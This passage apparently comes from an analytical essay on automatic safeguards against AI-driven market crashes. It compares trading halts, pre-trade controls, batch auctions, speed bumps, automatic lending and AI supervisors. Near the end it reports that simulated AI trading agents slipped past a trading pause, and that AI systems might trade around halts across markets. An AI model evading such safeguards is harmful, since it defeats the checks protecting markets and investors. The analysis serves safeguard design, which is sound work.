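These results come from a simplified market that always contains traders who know the stock is worth $100 and buy when it is cheaper, whereas many real buyers left during the Flash Crash. The agents also all work on a four-minute cycle. When the cycles varied between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, but still did in 97 percent of runs with 600. A drawback of the freeze is that it also stopped agents when there was no shock, on average 0.6 times in an hour for 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for 400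 Gemini agents.

A more general weakness of pre-trade controls is that each firm sees only its own orders. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that the US and European rules assume software that follows a set strategy under close human supervision. They also warn that if many AI agents have similar risk controls, the agents may all sell at once.

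### Trading in batches

Other rules change the pace of trading. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held perhaps every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect orders during each interval and then match them all at a single price, so it would not matter whose order arrived first within an interval.

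Suppose a market maker is offering a share at $50.01 when news raises its value to $50.10. In continuous trading, the market maker hurries to withdraw the offer while nine rivals hurry to accept it. The exchange handles one message at a time, so if all ten are equally fast, a rival wins nine times out of ten. The market maker then loses 9 cents on the share, and covers such losses by charging everyone a wider spread. In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to withdraw the offer. If not, the rivals must outbid each other, pushing the price towards $50.10. A rival that receives news a thousandth of a second earlier gains from this only if the news arrives just before the deadline, which happens about 1 percent of the time.

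Batch auctions therefore remove much of the reward for being slightly faster, and with it some of the pressure to hurry untested software into use. But they do little about a fault or a panic that lasts for minutes. Knight's faulty software would have run through 27,000 such auctions in 45 minutes. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), a theoretical study of supply and demand, concludes that auctions would have to be between five minutes and an hour apart to substantially reduce the effect of large trades on prices. Auctions that far apart would be much like repeated trading pauses throughout the day.

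Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in auctions every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it changed to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest companies with Korean stocks, which had no such change. Market makers in Taiwan lost more to faster traders after the switch, and trading costs rose in the busiest stocks. In the least traded stocks of the sample, other costs fell enough to cancel out the increase. The pandemic was spreading at the time, but the comparison with Korea should remove much of its effect.

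The change may have helped smaller companies. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports a later study which found that continuous trading made small and medium-sized Taiwanese stocks easier to trade and their prices more accurate. The drawback of batching is that no new price can form between auctions, and even the most urgent traders wait half the interval on average.

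None of this evidence shows whether batching prevents crashes, and the Taiwanese exchange did not rely on batching to prevent them. According to The Taiwan Monthly, the exchange's own publication, it already had a rule that interrupts trading in volatile stocks, so it had used batch auctions and automatic halts together. The move to continuous trading required only a slight change to that rule. Under the modified rule, the exchange postpones matching if the next price would be more than 3.5 percent from the average of the previous five minutes.

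*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not adopted the proposal. Indriawan and colleagues suggest this is because exchanges earn money from trading volume, and volume in Taiwan rose after the auctions ended. Batch auctions have spread further in Europe, where they run beside continuous markets and *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) describes them as a growing category. But the EU's securities regulator found in 2019 that 99.9 percent of the orders in such auctions took their prices from other markets, so the auctions could hardly protect those markets from a bad price.

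### A delay of 350 microseconds

The US exchange IEX responds to the same race for speed by delaying every incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). IEX receives other exchanges' prices without that delay, so it can update orders that follow those prices before a faster trader takes advantage of the old prices.

Such a delay, often called a speed bump, does not reduce the rate of trading. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, 1,000 still reach the market each second, only slightly later. The average person also takes about 660 times as long as the delay to react to a target on a screen, so it gives no one time to think.

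A delay is a check on harm only if something examines the order while it waits and can cancel it. Software can compare an order with a limit in 350 microseconds. A ten-minute wait for large payments gives a person time to telephone the supplier. The right length depends on who or what does the checking, and on how much honest customers lose by waiting.

### Lending that starts automatically

A halt stops people from selling, whereas an emergency loan can remove their reason to sell. Central banks usually decide case by case when to offer such loans. Danielsson and Uthemann propose facilities that would start lending automatically when a market indicator reached a set level.

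Suppose banks hold bonds normally worth $100 each. If many banks sell, the price will fall to $70, but a bank that sells at once can still get $90. A bank that fears a rush to sell will therefore join it. Suppose the central bank has also promised to lend $92 against each bond whenever the price drops below $95. A bank that needs cash then gets more by borrowing than by selling at $90, and it keeps the bond. If every bank knows this, few have a reason to rush, and the central bank may never have to lend.

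This is nearly the reverse of the magnet effect, because a promise of cash makes waiting safer. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, AI systems that expect the central bank to limit a fall have no reason to adopt strategies that profit only if prices fall further.

The $8 gap between the bond's normal value and the loan is called a haircut, and it protects the central bank if a borrower fails. But if the bonds are really worth only $60 because their issuer is in trouble, the central bank could still lose $32 on each. Banks may also take more risk if they know that cash will be available, so Danielsson and Uthemann suggest setting the haircuts and the acceptable collateral in advance. A loan would not have helped the funds in Seoul, because their forced sales did not come from a shortage of cash.

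### What each check misses

The table compares these checks with trading halts and AI supervisors.

| Check | Speed | What it measures | What it misses | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Seconds after the trigger | A fall in one price or an index | Slow falls, and faults that barely move prices | Everyone stops trading, usually for minutes |
| Pre-trade control | Before the order reaches the market | One firm's orders and running totals | Harm that builds up across many firms | The firm loses a good trade |
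| Batch auction | Always running | Nothing; it collects orders for a fixed time | Anything that lasts much longer than the interval | No alarms, but everyone always waits |
| Speed bump | Always running | Nothing, unless software inspects the waiting orders | Nearly everything except races between fast traders | No alarms, but everyone waits very slightly |
| Automatic lending | Potentially seconds, if the collateral is ready | A market indicator, such as a price | Losses on assets that are really worth less | The central bank takes on needless risk |
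| AI supervisor | Seconds to minutes | Whatever data it receives | Errors it shares with the systems it watches | An innocent firm has to wait for a review |

Halts can work even when nobody knows the cause of the trouble, an advantage that the table does not show. A pre-trade control works only if its designers have described a bad order beforehand, and automatic lending helps only if the problem is a shortage of cash. A halt can stop a fault that nobody foresaw, provided that the fault moves the number that triggers the halt. That is a good reason to keep a halt as a backup to the other checks.

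But even a fast halt may not be enough. Danielsson and Uthemann think halts may fail against AI systems that anticipate and trade around them in several markets at once. The simulated agents got past the LULD pause without trying to.

The fourth premise is false as it stands, because a limit on orders or a second-source rule can sometimes prevent harm that a halt would only interrupt. A narrower version is more plausible. A halt is probably the best automatic check when harm is building up quickly, its cause is unknown, it shows up in a number that software can monitor, and stopping is safe.
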